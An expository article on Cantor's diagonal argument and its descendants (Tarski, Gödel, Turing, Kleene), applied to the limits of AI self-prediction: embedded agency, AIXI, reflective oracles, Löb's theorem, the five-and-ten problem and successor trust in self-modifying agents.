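# Cantor's diagonal argument and the limits of AI self-modeling

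## What is the diagonal argument, and how do Tarski's, Gödel's and Turing's theorems use it?

Cantor's diagonal argument is a method of proof that applies each item on a list to itself and reverses the result, which builds something that isn't on the list. Georg Cantor, the German mathematician who founded set theory, published it in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are larger than others. Over the next half-century, Kurt Gödel used the same construction to show that a consistent axiom system for arithmetic leaves some statements that can neither be proved nor disproved, Alfred Tarski used it to show that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Alan Turing used it to show that no program can answer certain questions about all programs. AI researchers now cite these theorems when they ask how good an AI system's self-model (its representation of its own code, reasoning or future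 behaviour) can be.

A diagonal contradiction needs a system that represents every function of the relevant kind and a reversal that changes every value. Many mistakes about these theorems come from forgetting to check for both.

### Cantor's proof

Take four sequences of four binary digits and write them in a table.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
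| Row 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The diagonal, in bold, is 0011. Changing each 0 to a 1 and each 1 to a 0 gives 1100. This differs from row 1 in the first digit, row 2 in the second, row 3 in the third and row 4 in the fourth, so it is not one of the table's rows. The flip is necessary because the unflipped diagonal can be in the table, as it is here in row 3.

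With four rows this is unsurprising, since there are sixteen sequences of length four. But the same procedure works on an infinite list of infinite sequences. The nth digit of the new sequence is the opposite of the nth digit of the nth row, so the new sequence differs from every row in at least one digit. Adding it to the list does not complete it, because the longer list has its own diagonal. So no list of infinite binary sequences is complete, even though the list has a row for every whole number. Cantor had already proved in 1874 that no list contains all the real numbers, and his *On an elementary question in set theory* (1891) opens by recalling that proof. The diagonal proof is simpler and needs no facts about real numbers.

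The diagonal argument also works for sets whose members cannot be listed. Suppose each member of a set A is assigned a subset of A, and let D be the set of members that do not belong to their own assigned subset. For example, if the assignment is 1 → {1, 2}, 2 → {3} and 3 → the empty set, then D is {2, 3}. D cannot be the subset assigned to any member x, because x belongs to exactly one of D and the subset assigned to x. Every set therefore has more subsets than members, so there is no largest infinity.

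Bertrand Russell applied Cantor's diagonal step to the collection of all sets that are not members of themselves. That collection is a member of itself exactly if it is not. This contradiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* traces in print to 1903, led set theorists to restrict which descriptions define a set. Constructivists, who accept only what they can construct, objected to treating an infinite collection as a finished object with a size. They can still accept that no list contains all the sequences, but many reject the ranking of infinities that Cantor built on that result.

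### One scheme for all the proofs

Cantor's text contains the general pattern. In a passage reprinted in Noson Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), Cantor supposes that a single function of two variables, φ(x, z), yields every 0-or-1 function of x as z varies. He then picks the function g(x) that differs from φ(x, x) for every x. F. William Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted in 2006) turned the pattern into a theorem of category theory, the study of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky restated the theorem for ordinary sets and functions.

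Let A be a set of labels and Y a set of values. Each label a stands for a function from A to Y, and f(x, a) is the value of that function at x. In Cantor's table, a is the row and x is the position in the row. A label a represents a function g if f(x, a) = g(x) for every x. The theorem is that if every function from A to Y has a label that represents it, then every map t from Y to Y has a fixed point, meaning a value y with t(y) = y.

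1. Take any t and define g(x) = t(f(x, x)).
2. Since f represents every function, some label a represents g, so f(x, a) = g(x) for all x.
3. Put x = a. Then f(a, a) = g(a) = t(f(a, a)).
4. So f(a, a) is a fixed point of t.

The theorem's contrapositive is that if some t has no fixed point, then f fails to represent some function. This gives Cantor's theorem when the values are 0 and 1, because the t that swaps them has no fixed point.

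For plain sets, only the backward reading is useful. Higuchi (2026) proves in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that a table can represent every function from A to Y only if Y has exactly one value, because a set with two or more values always has a map without a fixed point. The forward reading becomes useful when the table needs to represent fewer functions, such as only those a formula can express. Yanofsky points out that the proof requires a label for just one function, the g of step 1.

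The argument doesn't need the diagonal itself either. Any path that changes at least one entry in every row will work, and Yanofsky proves a version of the theorem for such paths. In the table above, flipping the second digit of row 1, the first of row 2, the fourth of row 3 and the third of row 4, and keeping each in its original position, gives 0010, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky therefore asks whether self-reference is really essential to these paradoxes, and leaves the question open.

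### From the liar to Tarski and Gödel

The oldest case is the liar sentence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *self reference* gives in its standard form as "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. The philosopher W. V. Quine avoided the word "this" by appending the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" to its own quotation. In the scheme, the labels are phrases, f(x, a) records whether phrase a is true of phrase x, and the reversal is negation.

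Yanofsky shows that calling such sentences meaningless, rather than true or false, does not by itself solve the problem. The reversal can be extended to send "true" to "false", and both "false" and "meaningless" to "true". It still has no fixed point, so the sentence that calls itself false or meaningless is as paradoxical as the original.

English is too loose to yield a theorem here, but arithmetic can yield one because we can give every formula a code number and then treat statements about formulas as statements about numbers. In what follows, T is an axiom system that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and #G is the code number of a sentence G. Higuchi sets out the following construction, called the diagonal lemma.

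Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking formula number n, which has one blank, and filling the blank with the number n. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so arithmetic can express it. Now choose any property α that a formula can express, and write the formula "d(_) has the property α". This formula has a code, e. Fill its blank with e and call the resulting sentence G. By the definition of d, the code of G is d(e), while G itself amounts to the claim that d(e) has the property α. So T proves

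G ↔ α(#G).

So for any expressible property, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Yanofsky derives the lemma from the general scheme by treating formulas that T proves equivalent as the same. Higuchi warns that this step needs care because two equivalent formulas have different code numbers, so a statement about codes can be true of one and false of the other. The construction above avoids this problem by working with the codes directly.

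Tarski's theorem follows from the lemma. Suppose T had a truth formula True, such that T proves True(#H) ↔ H for every sentence H. Applying the lemma to "not True" gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ not True(#L). By assumption, T also proves L ↔ True(#L), which is a contradiction, so a consistent T has no such formula. The theorem does not rule out a truth formula for a restricted part of the language, or a truth formula for arithmetic written in a richer language.

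Unlike truth, provability can be expressed in arithmetic, because a proof is a finite object that a program can check. Arithmetic therefore has a formula for "there is a proof of the sentence with code y". Applying the lemma to the negation of this formula gives Gödel's sentence, which T proves equivalent to its own unprovability. If T proved Gödel's sentence, T could verify the proof and would therefore prove that the sentence is provable. But T would also prove that the sentence is unprovable, which is a contradiction. So if T is consistent, it does not prove the sentence, and the sentence is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability.

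To show that T does not refute the sentence either, Higuchi also assumes that whenever T proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, such a number does exist. Gödel made a similar assumption. J. Barkley Rosser later removed the need for it by using a different sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that for any proof of that sentence, there is a smaller-numbered proof of its negation.

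Lawvere reaches incompleteness by a route that I find more illuminating than the usual one.

 

Suppose T were consistent and settled every sentence. Then "provable" would coincide with "true" for every sentence, and the provability formula would be the truth formula that Tarski's theorem rules out. Since provability is expressible and truth is not, they must differ for at least one sentence. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, which bear on whether a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable, require facts about provability beyond those the diagonal lemma supplies.

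### Turing and the halting problem

The textbook version for computers concerns halting. Suppose a program H could correctly report, for any program p and any input, whether p eventually halts on that input. We could then write a program q that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H reports that p halts, q loops forever, and if H reports that p does not halt, q halts. When q is run on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. So H cannot exist, and the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program answers this yes-or-no question correctly in all of its infinitely many cases.

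Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Turing (1936), though writers usually credit the proof to that paper. The machines in Turing (1936) have no provision for stopping. They print binary digits, and Turing calls a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many of them and "circular" if it prints only finitely many.

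A list of all the computable sequences exists, because there are no more of them than there are programs. Turing begins with a fallacious argument that there can be no such list, since flipping its diagonal would give a computable sequence missing from it. The argument wrongly assumes that a machine can compute the flipped diagonal. To do so, the machine would have to weed out the circular machines, and Turing proves that no machine can do this in general.

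Turing's proof uses the plain diagonal, without flipping its digits. He worried that the flipped version, though sound, might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He supposes that a tester for circle-freeness exists, and builds a machine that goes through all machine numbers, tests each, and copies out the diagonal. Eventually the machine reaches its own number. If the tester classifies it as circle-free, the machine must compute a digit of its own output by first computing that same digit, so it never prints another. If the tester classifies it as circular, the machine skips its own number and keeps printing forever. In both cases the machine does the opposite of what the tester's result implies, and this reversal replaces the flipping of digits.

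Hamkins and Nenu sketch the flipped version and stress that nothing like the modern self-referential proof appears in Turing's paper. That seems a little too strong, since Turing's machine has to process its own number, but they are right on the main point. Turing goes on to prove that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. This printing problem is nearly the same as the halting problem, since a machine can be treated as stopping when it prints a chosen symbol. Stephen Kleene published the familiar halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the undecidability of the halting problem.

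Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to any property of the function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide, for arbitrary programs, which of them have such a property. Higuchi gives the example of always returning zero. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and returns zero if that run finishes. The new program always returns zero if and only if p halts on x, so a reliable test for "always returns zero" would solve the halting problem.

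The theorem applies only to properties of what programs compute. Some properties of the source text are trivial to decide, such as whether it contains a given character. The theorem also rules out only methods that work for every program. It may still be possible to prove that one particular program always returns zero, or to find a method that works for a large and useful class of programs. Turing noted in a 1936 footnote that there is no general process for recognising circle-free machines, but that one can often show that certain classes of machines are circle-free.

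### Programs that contain their own code

None of this prevents a program from having a complete description of itself. Here is a program in the language Python that prints its own source code without reading it from outside, which programmers call a quine:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part of the program before the second semicolon stores a template, which is text with a gap in it, under the name s. The part after it prints the template with the gap filled by the template itself. The gap is the marker %r, which inserts the text with quotation marks around it, and %% comes out as a single percent sign. The program therefore uses the same text twice, once as the pattern and once as the data to insert. The template does not contain a copy of the whole program, so there is no infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions. Gödel's sentence is built the same way, by filling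 the blank in a formula with the formula's own code.

Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this. For every computable way h of transforming programs into programs, some program e computes the same function as h(e). To find e, let q(x) be the program that runs x on x's own text and then, if the output is a program, behaves like that output. Applying q and then h is computable, so some program b does it. Let e = q(b). By the definition of q, e behaves like the output of b on its own text, which is h(q(b)) = h(e).

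In practice, a programmer may write "let c be the code of this program" as a line in any program, and some actual program will behave accordingly. It can print c, measure it, simulate it or pass it to another program. This also gives a quick proof of Rice's theorem, because a program can obtain its own code, run the supposed decider on it, and then compute a function for which the decider's answer is wrong. The fixed point here is a program that computes the same function after h is applied, even if its code changes. For example, if h adds 1 to a program's number, no number stays the same, but some two consecutive programs on the list compute the same function.

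Yanofsky presents Kleene's theorem as an instance of the general scheme. *The gate of self-address* (2026) disagrees, arguing that Lawvere's scheme covers only transformations that depend on what a program computes, while Kleene's theorem also covers those that depend on how the program is written. The objection looks correct, because Yanofsky's proof treats the transformation h as a map from functions to functions, but an arbitrary h may send two programs for the same function to programs for different functions. Kleene's theorem therefore needs its own proof, although it resembles the results that the scheme covers.

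### Ways out

One way to escape the diagonal argument is to represent fewer functions. Set theorists did this after Russell's paradox, and Tarski's theorem allows it for truth in a restricted language. *The No Barber Principle* (2026) proposes a more drastic approach, which is to block the copying step that turns x into the pair (x, x), so that nobody can form f(x, x).

Another way to restrict the available functions is to give up negation. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, point to logics in which every operator is monotone, meaning that strengthening the input never weakens the output. Under mild conditions such operators always have fixed points, and the paradoxes do not arise. Higuchi describes a concrete system of this kind, in which sets of numbers act on sets of numbers. The set {14, 98} encodes two instructions, "always output 4" and "output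 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Such sets represent every function in which each output depends on a finite amount of positive information about the input, and any set can be applied to itself without paradox. The system cannot express "output 7 unless the input contains 1".

Computer science mostly takes a different approach and allows computations that never give an answer. A universal interpreter, a program that runs any program on any input, does exist. Let f(x, a) be the result of running program a on input x, and let g(x) = 1 − f(x, x). Since g is a program, it has a code a, and the scheme yields f(a, a) = 1 − f(a, a). This is not a contradiction, because the computation runs forever and neither side has a value. "No answer" works as a fixed point here, whereas "meaningless" failed for the liar, because a program cannot in general detect that another computation will never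 finish and respond to that fact. The interpreter therefore sometimes gives no answer, and there is no general way to tell in advance when this will happen.

The remaining way out is to change the set of possible values. If answers are probabilities, the natural reversal sends p to 1 − p, which has the fixed point 1/2. A forecaster who announces probability p for an event that will then happen with probability 1 − p is right only when p is 1/2. Every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, but a map with a jump may not. For example, if the event is certain when the forecast is at most 1/2 and impossible otherwise, no forecast is correct. When there is a jump, probabilities help only if something smooths it out. Reflective oracles do this by answering at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

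## Can an agent predict itself, or a world that contains it?

An embedded agent is part of the world that it reasons about and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with someone playing a video game. The player can hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about their own brain, because it is outside the game. *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two arguments that an embedded agent cannot model its world this way. The first is about size, because the model would be too big to fit in the agent, and the second is about self-reference, because the model would change the world it describes.

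### The size argument

MIRI writes, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." An agent that models its world in every detail must also model itself in every detail, because it is part of that world. That self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room for anything else.

The size argument does not hold in general. Quines show that a program can have complete access to its own code without any regress, and still have room for other instructions. A world with simple laws and a simple starting state also has a short exact description, however large it grows. But no method can shorten every state, because there are 2ⁿ possible states of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits. The size argument therefore applies to an agent that must store an arbitrary state of its world, but not to one whose world has a short description.

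MIRI concedes most of this. An agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. It would then lack computation rather than storage. For example, a program with access to its own code might run that code to predict its next output. Each copy then starts another, and none reaches an answer.

The usual theory of rational belief does not account for an agent in this position. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis about the world, and updates it as observations come in. The theory assumes that the agent knows everything its hypotheses imply. Logical induction, which the next section covers, drops that assumption.

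Suppose instead that none of the agent's hypotheses is true. The agent still predicts almost as well as the best of them. If a hypothesis h has prior probability π(h), the agent gives any sequence of observations at least π(h) times the probability that h gives it. If we define loss as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happens, the agent's total loss exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)). With a prior of 1/1024, that is ten bits over the agent's whole future. Other guarantees fail, though. The failures MIRI lists include probabilities that swing back and forth forever, poor calibration and wrong conclusions about what causes what.

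### Predictions that change the outcome

MIRI illustrates the self-reference argument with someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. The map would be wrong even if there were only two possible routes and it contained a single bit of information, so its size is irrelevant. In the diagonal scheme, the builders' rule has no fixed point because it sends each predicted route to a different actual route. If the builders followed the map instead, every map would be accurate. Being part of the world therefore defeats prediction only if the world responds to the prediction in a way that leaves no prediction correct.

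Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine could not fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeys classical physics. One of his arguments used Gödel's theorem to claim that a machine cannot predict whether it will be able to answer a later question about the consistency of its own information. This argument is weak, because an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which is easy to predict. Donald MacKay argued from 1960 that even if determinism is true, a person's choice stays open from their own point of view until they make it.

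In Michael Scriven's version, from the mid-1960s, a contrary agent learns what it is predicted to do and does the opposite. Nobody has to tell the agent the prediction, because it has the same data as the predictor and repeats the predictor's calculation. Reversing the answer at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, since the agent's calculation includes the same reversal. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle.

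In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that this conclusion depends on an unstated premise. The amount of calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the agent does, and vice versa. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would let both finish, but Lewis and Richardson found no reason to believe this. Without the premise, the predictor succeeds whenever it finishes and the agent does not. The argument then shows only that for every predictor there is some agent it cannot predict, which is much weaker than showing that there is an agent no predictor can predict. Giving the agent unlimited time does not help Scriven, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop.

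As in the halting argument, for any program P designed to predict whether other programs output 0 or 1, we can write a program A that runs P on A's own code and outputs the opposite of P's prediction. P therefore either gets A wrong or never answers. If P does answer, however, A has a definite output, which any other program can find by running A.

If a predictor has to reveal its prediction before the agent acts, a single agent can defeat every predictor. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes such an agent, a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given "red". More information, time or computing power doesn't help the predictor, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. The box is consistent with determinism and easy to build. An outside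 observer whose forecast never reaches the box can correctly say that the predictor will announce "green" and that the box will then flash red. The predictor can know this too, even while it announces "green", so the box only limits what a predictor can truthfully announce to it.

Ismael adds a physical reason why determinism does not guarantee that a predictor inside the world could be perfect. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict everything because it knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. But a list of past events fixes the future only if it is complete, and no part of the world can establish that it is. In special relativity, some influences on a future event always come from regions whose light has not yet reached the predictor. These points are correct, but the puzzle about the box does not depend on them, because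 even a predictor with complete information would fail.

David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) proves a limit on self-prediction without using a contrary agent. An inference device has a setting, which includes the question put to it, and a conclusion, which is "yes" in some possible histories of the universe and "no" in others. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setting guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the quantity has that value. No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would need a setting that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion 'no'?", and both answers are wrong.

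Two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. Suppose the first is set to answer whether the second concludes "yes", and the second is set to answer whether the first concludes "no". If the first is right, their conclusions are the same, but if the second is right, their conclusions are opposite, so they cannot both be right. The definition of inference does not depend on computing speed or any particular laws of physics, so the result covers measurement and memory as well as prediction. The definition also requires a guaranteed answer to every question about a quantity, so a device can fail to meet it and still be right about nearly everything.

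### AIXI and the grain of truth

The problem persists even for an agent with no limits on size or speed, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so none of the environments it considers contains it. It is a dualist in the sense that it treats itself as made of different stuff from the world.

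An obvious repair is to make the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They considered a trivial environment in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct observation sequence falls to zero, while the probability AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes this for all deterministic environments. The bad action sequences are uncomputable and chosen adversarially, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices.

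If the true environment contains an agent like AIXI, AIXI's prior gives that environment no probability, so the prior lacks a "grain of truth". This matters most when several agents try to learn about each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a large set of strategies for which the grain-of-truth condition holds.

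It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of players who repeat this game and consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same form. This is no longer true if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Adding the missing best response to the set may not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the other player's beliefs must then change to cover the new strategy. This changes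 that player's best response, which may again be missing from the set.

The game of matching pennies shows why two agents cannot always predict each other. Each player shows heads or tails; the first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If the first shows heads, the second will predict this and show tails. But the first will predict that and show tails too, and so on. No pair of moves is consistent with both players predicting correctly and playing to win. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes. Even a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs does not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the same device.

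In game theory, the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. But this analysis lists the players separately and treats them differently from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment, like rocks.

### Reflective oracles

Their solution was the reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult that same device. A query consists of a program T, an input x, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. T may flip coins and may query the oracle. Let P(1) and P(0) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 on x when it uses the oracle. In the definition by Leike and colleagues, the oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

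- If P(1) > p, the oracle answers 1.
- If P(0) > 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In every other case the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any probabilities. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the second condition is equivalent to P(1) < p, so either answer is allowed only when P(1) is exactly p. If T sometimes runs forever, then P(0) and P(1) add to less than 1, and either answer is allowed for every p from P(1) to 1 − P(0).

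Let T be a program that queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose 1 − q is above 1/2. The first condition makes the oracle answer 1, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is below 1/2. The second condition makes the oracle answer 0, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is also a contradiction.
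3. So q = 1/2, and T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither condition applies in this case, so the oracle is free to answer at random.

The same reasoning works for thresholds other than 1/2. If T instead queries whether the probability is above 0.9, the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.1, and T outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.9. The contrary program has a fixed point because the oracle can randomise exactly at the threshold, where a definite answer would jump from one value to the other.

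Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that meets such conditions for all queries at once. To choose between two actions, an agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₀ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₀ are the expected values of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer identifies the better action, and can be random only if the two values are equal. When several such agents interact, their choices always form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each agent's 50/50 choice between heads and tails comes from the oracle's random answers.

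Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer's probability that converge on the right value, but it never indicates when a guess is close enough. Their construction considers more and more queries and tries approximate answers on an ever finer grid. It checks in finite time whether these answers satisfy the conditions so far, and backtracks if they don't. It follows that reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem. If one could, a program could use it to determine when the guesses had settled, compute the oracle's answer about itself, and then do the opposite with certainty.

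### Agents with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over that set. A Bayesian agent can therefore assign positive probability to a world that contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the agents don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads and wins only a third of the time. Both priors contain the truth, but each agent also thinks it very likely that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. So neither experiments, and they never reach an equilibrium. Agents can avoid this problem by using Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks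 a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The probability that each agent is playing a nearly best response then converges to 1.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 work had not fully proved the case Kalai and Lehrer originally posed, in which players know the game and repeat it forever. They supplied the proof and explained why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, players in a game such as matching pennies almost never face an exact tie, so they stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting excludes arbitrary real-valued changes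 to the payoffs, and that the oracle's answers about programs that never halt are flexible enough to make the values exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but it makes the result rely on exact ties, which a physical agent could not expect to have.

The same tools apply to an agent that predicts itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions instead of planning them. It bases this prediction on what it has learned about its own behaviour, then picks the best next action given the prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues proved that reflective oracles can make this assumption true.

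Meulemans and colleagues go further by dropping the boundary between agent and environment. Their agents form hypotheses about whole universes that generate both the agent's actions and its observations. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical agents playing the prisoner's dilemma can each reason that the other will make the same choice, and so cooperate, whereas standard game theory prescribes defection.

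These agents can use reflective oracles, but Meulemans and colleagues also constructed an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor. It answers questions about the probability of the next bit in a sequence under a weighted mixture of all programs that can consult the inductor itself. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt. But all agents that use it must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

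All these constructions stay consistent by giving up certainty. In matching pennies, an agent that knows its opponent's entire code can still only assign heads a probability of 1/2. That forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 1/2 happen half the time, but it doesn't help the agent win the next round. The agents must also share an oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify for separate players, though it is more natural for one agent that predicts itself.

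The other drawback of the reflective version of AIXI is that it assumes unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent and underappreciated approach, partly because it has better computability guarantees than anyone has proved for the original AIXI. But they call its unbounded computation a serious limitation, and say this leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

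## Can an agent trust its own reasoning and that of its successors?

An agent that improves itself has to rely on future reasoning by a later version that may reason much better. If both versions reason from the same axioms, two theorems of mathematical logic prevent the agent from justifying this reliance in the obvious way, which is to prove that everything the later version proves is true.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

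As before, let T be an axiom system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for the arithmetical sentence "T proves P". Gödel's first theorem shows that if T is consistent, T does not prove Gödel's sentence G. The argument is simple enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

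In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence that, unlike Gödel's, amounts to the claim that T does prove it. Martin Löb answered with a more general theorem, published in 1955: if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. T proves that Henkin's sentence follows from its own provability, so T also proves the sentence itself.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P".
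2. Reason inside T, and suppose □L. Then T proves □L → P. T also proves □L, because T can check any proof that exists. Putting these together, T proves P. So □L → □P.
3. By assumption □P → P, so □L → P.
4. That is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check this proof, so it proves □L, and step 3 then gives P.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1", because □P → P then means that T does not prove 0 = 1. In general, a consistent T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves, where the assurance adds nothing. It therefore cannot prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. The principle may still hold, and a stronger system may be able to prove it.

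### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent about its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent A that can take $5 or $10 and a universe U that pays out whatever A takes. Each program can read the other's code, which quines make possible.

```
A: search for proofs of
     "if A takes 5, U pays x; and if A takes 10, U pays y"
   if a proof turns up with x > y, take 5
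   otherwise, take 10
U: pay what A takes
```

The agent seems certain to take the $10, since there should be no proof that taking the $5 pays more. But let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and since 5 > 0, A takes the 5.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
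4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can follow this argument, because it has the code of A and U.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every sentence the agent proves here is true, but "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent can't learn from it what it would have received by taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find such a proof.

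The agent could instead search through proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds about the payoffs of both actions. In this simple universe, it would take the $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If U computed the same payoffs in a complicated way, the shortest proof could again be the spurious one.

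Uncertainty about its own actions solves only part of an agent's problem, though it is often suggested as a solution because a real agent's hardware might always fail. It does prevent division by zero, which occurs when a standard Bayesian agent estimates the value of an action by conditioning on taking it and that action has probability zero. But an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its probabilities are well defined, but it expects going right to be a disaster because it would then be broken, so its estimate reflects the effects of the damage rather than those of going right.

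Forced exploration makes the agent sometimes take each action at random. One way to do this is to have it take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. If it faces similar choices often enough, it learns what taking the $10 pays. The exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent, which could otherwise treat exploratory moves as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary ones.

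Even then, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not predict it or regards it as a one-off, but the interviewer would not hire an agent with a settled policy of stealing. Exploration would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

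### Trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when a formal theory T proves that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor with the same rule. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b serves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must infer from the existence of such a proof that b does serve the goal, even for actions it has not examined. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that this inference holds only for actions that T already proves serve the goal. The agent would therefore have to check the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building it.

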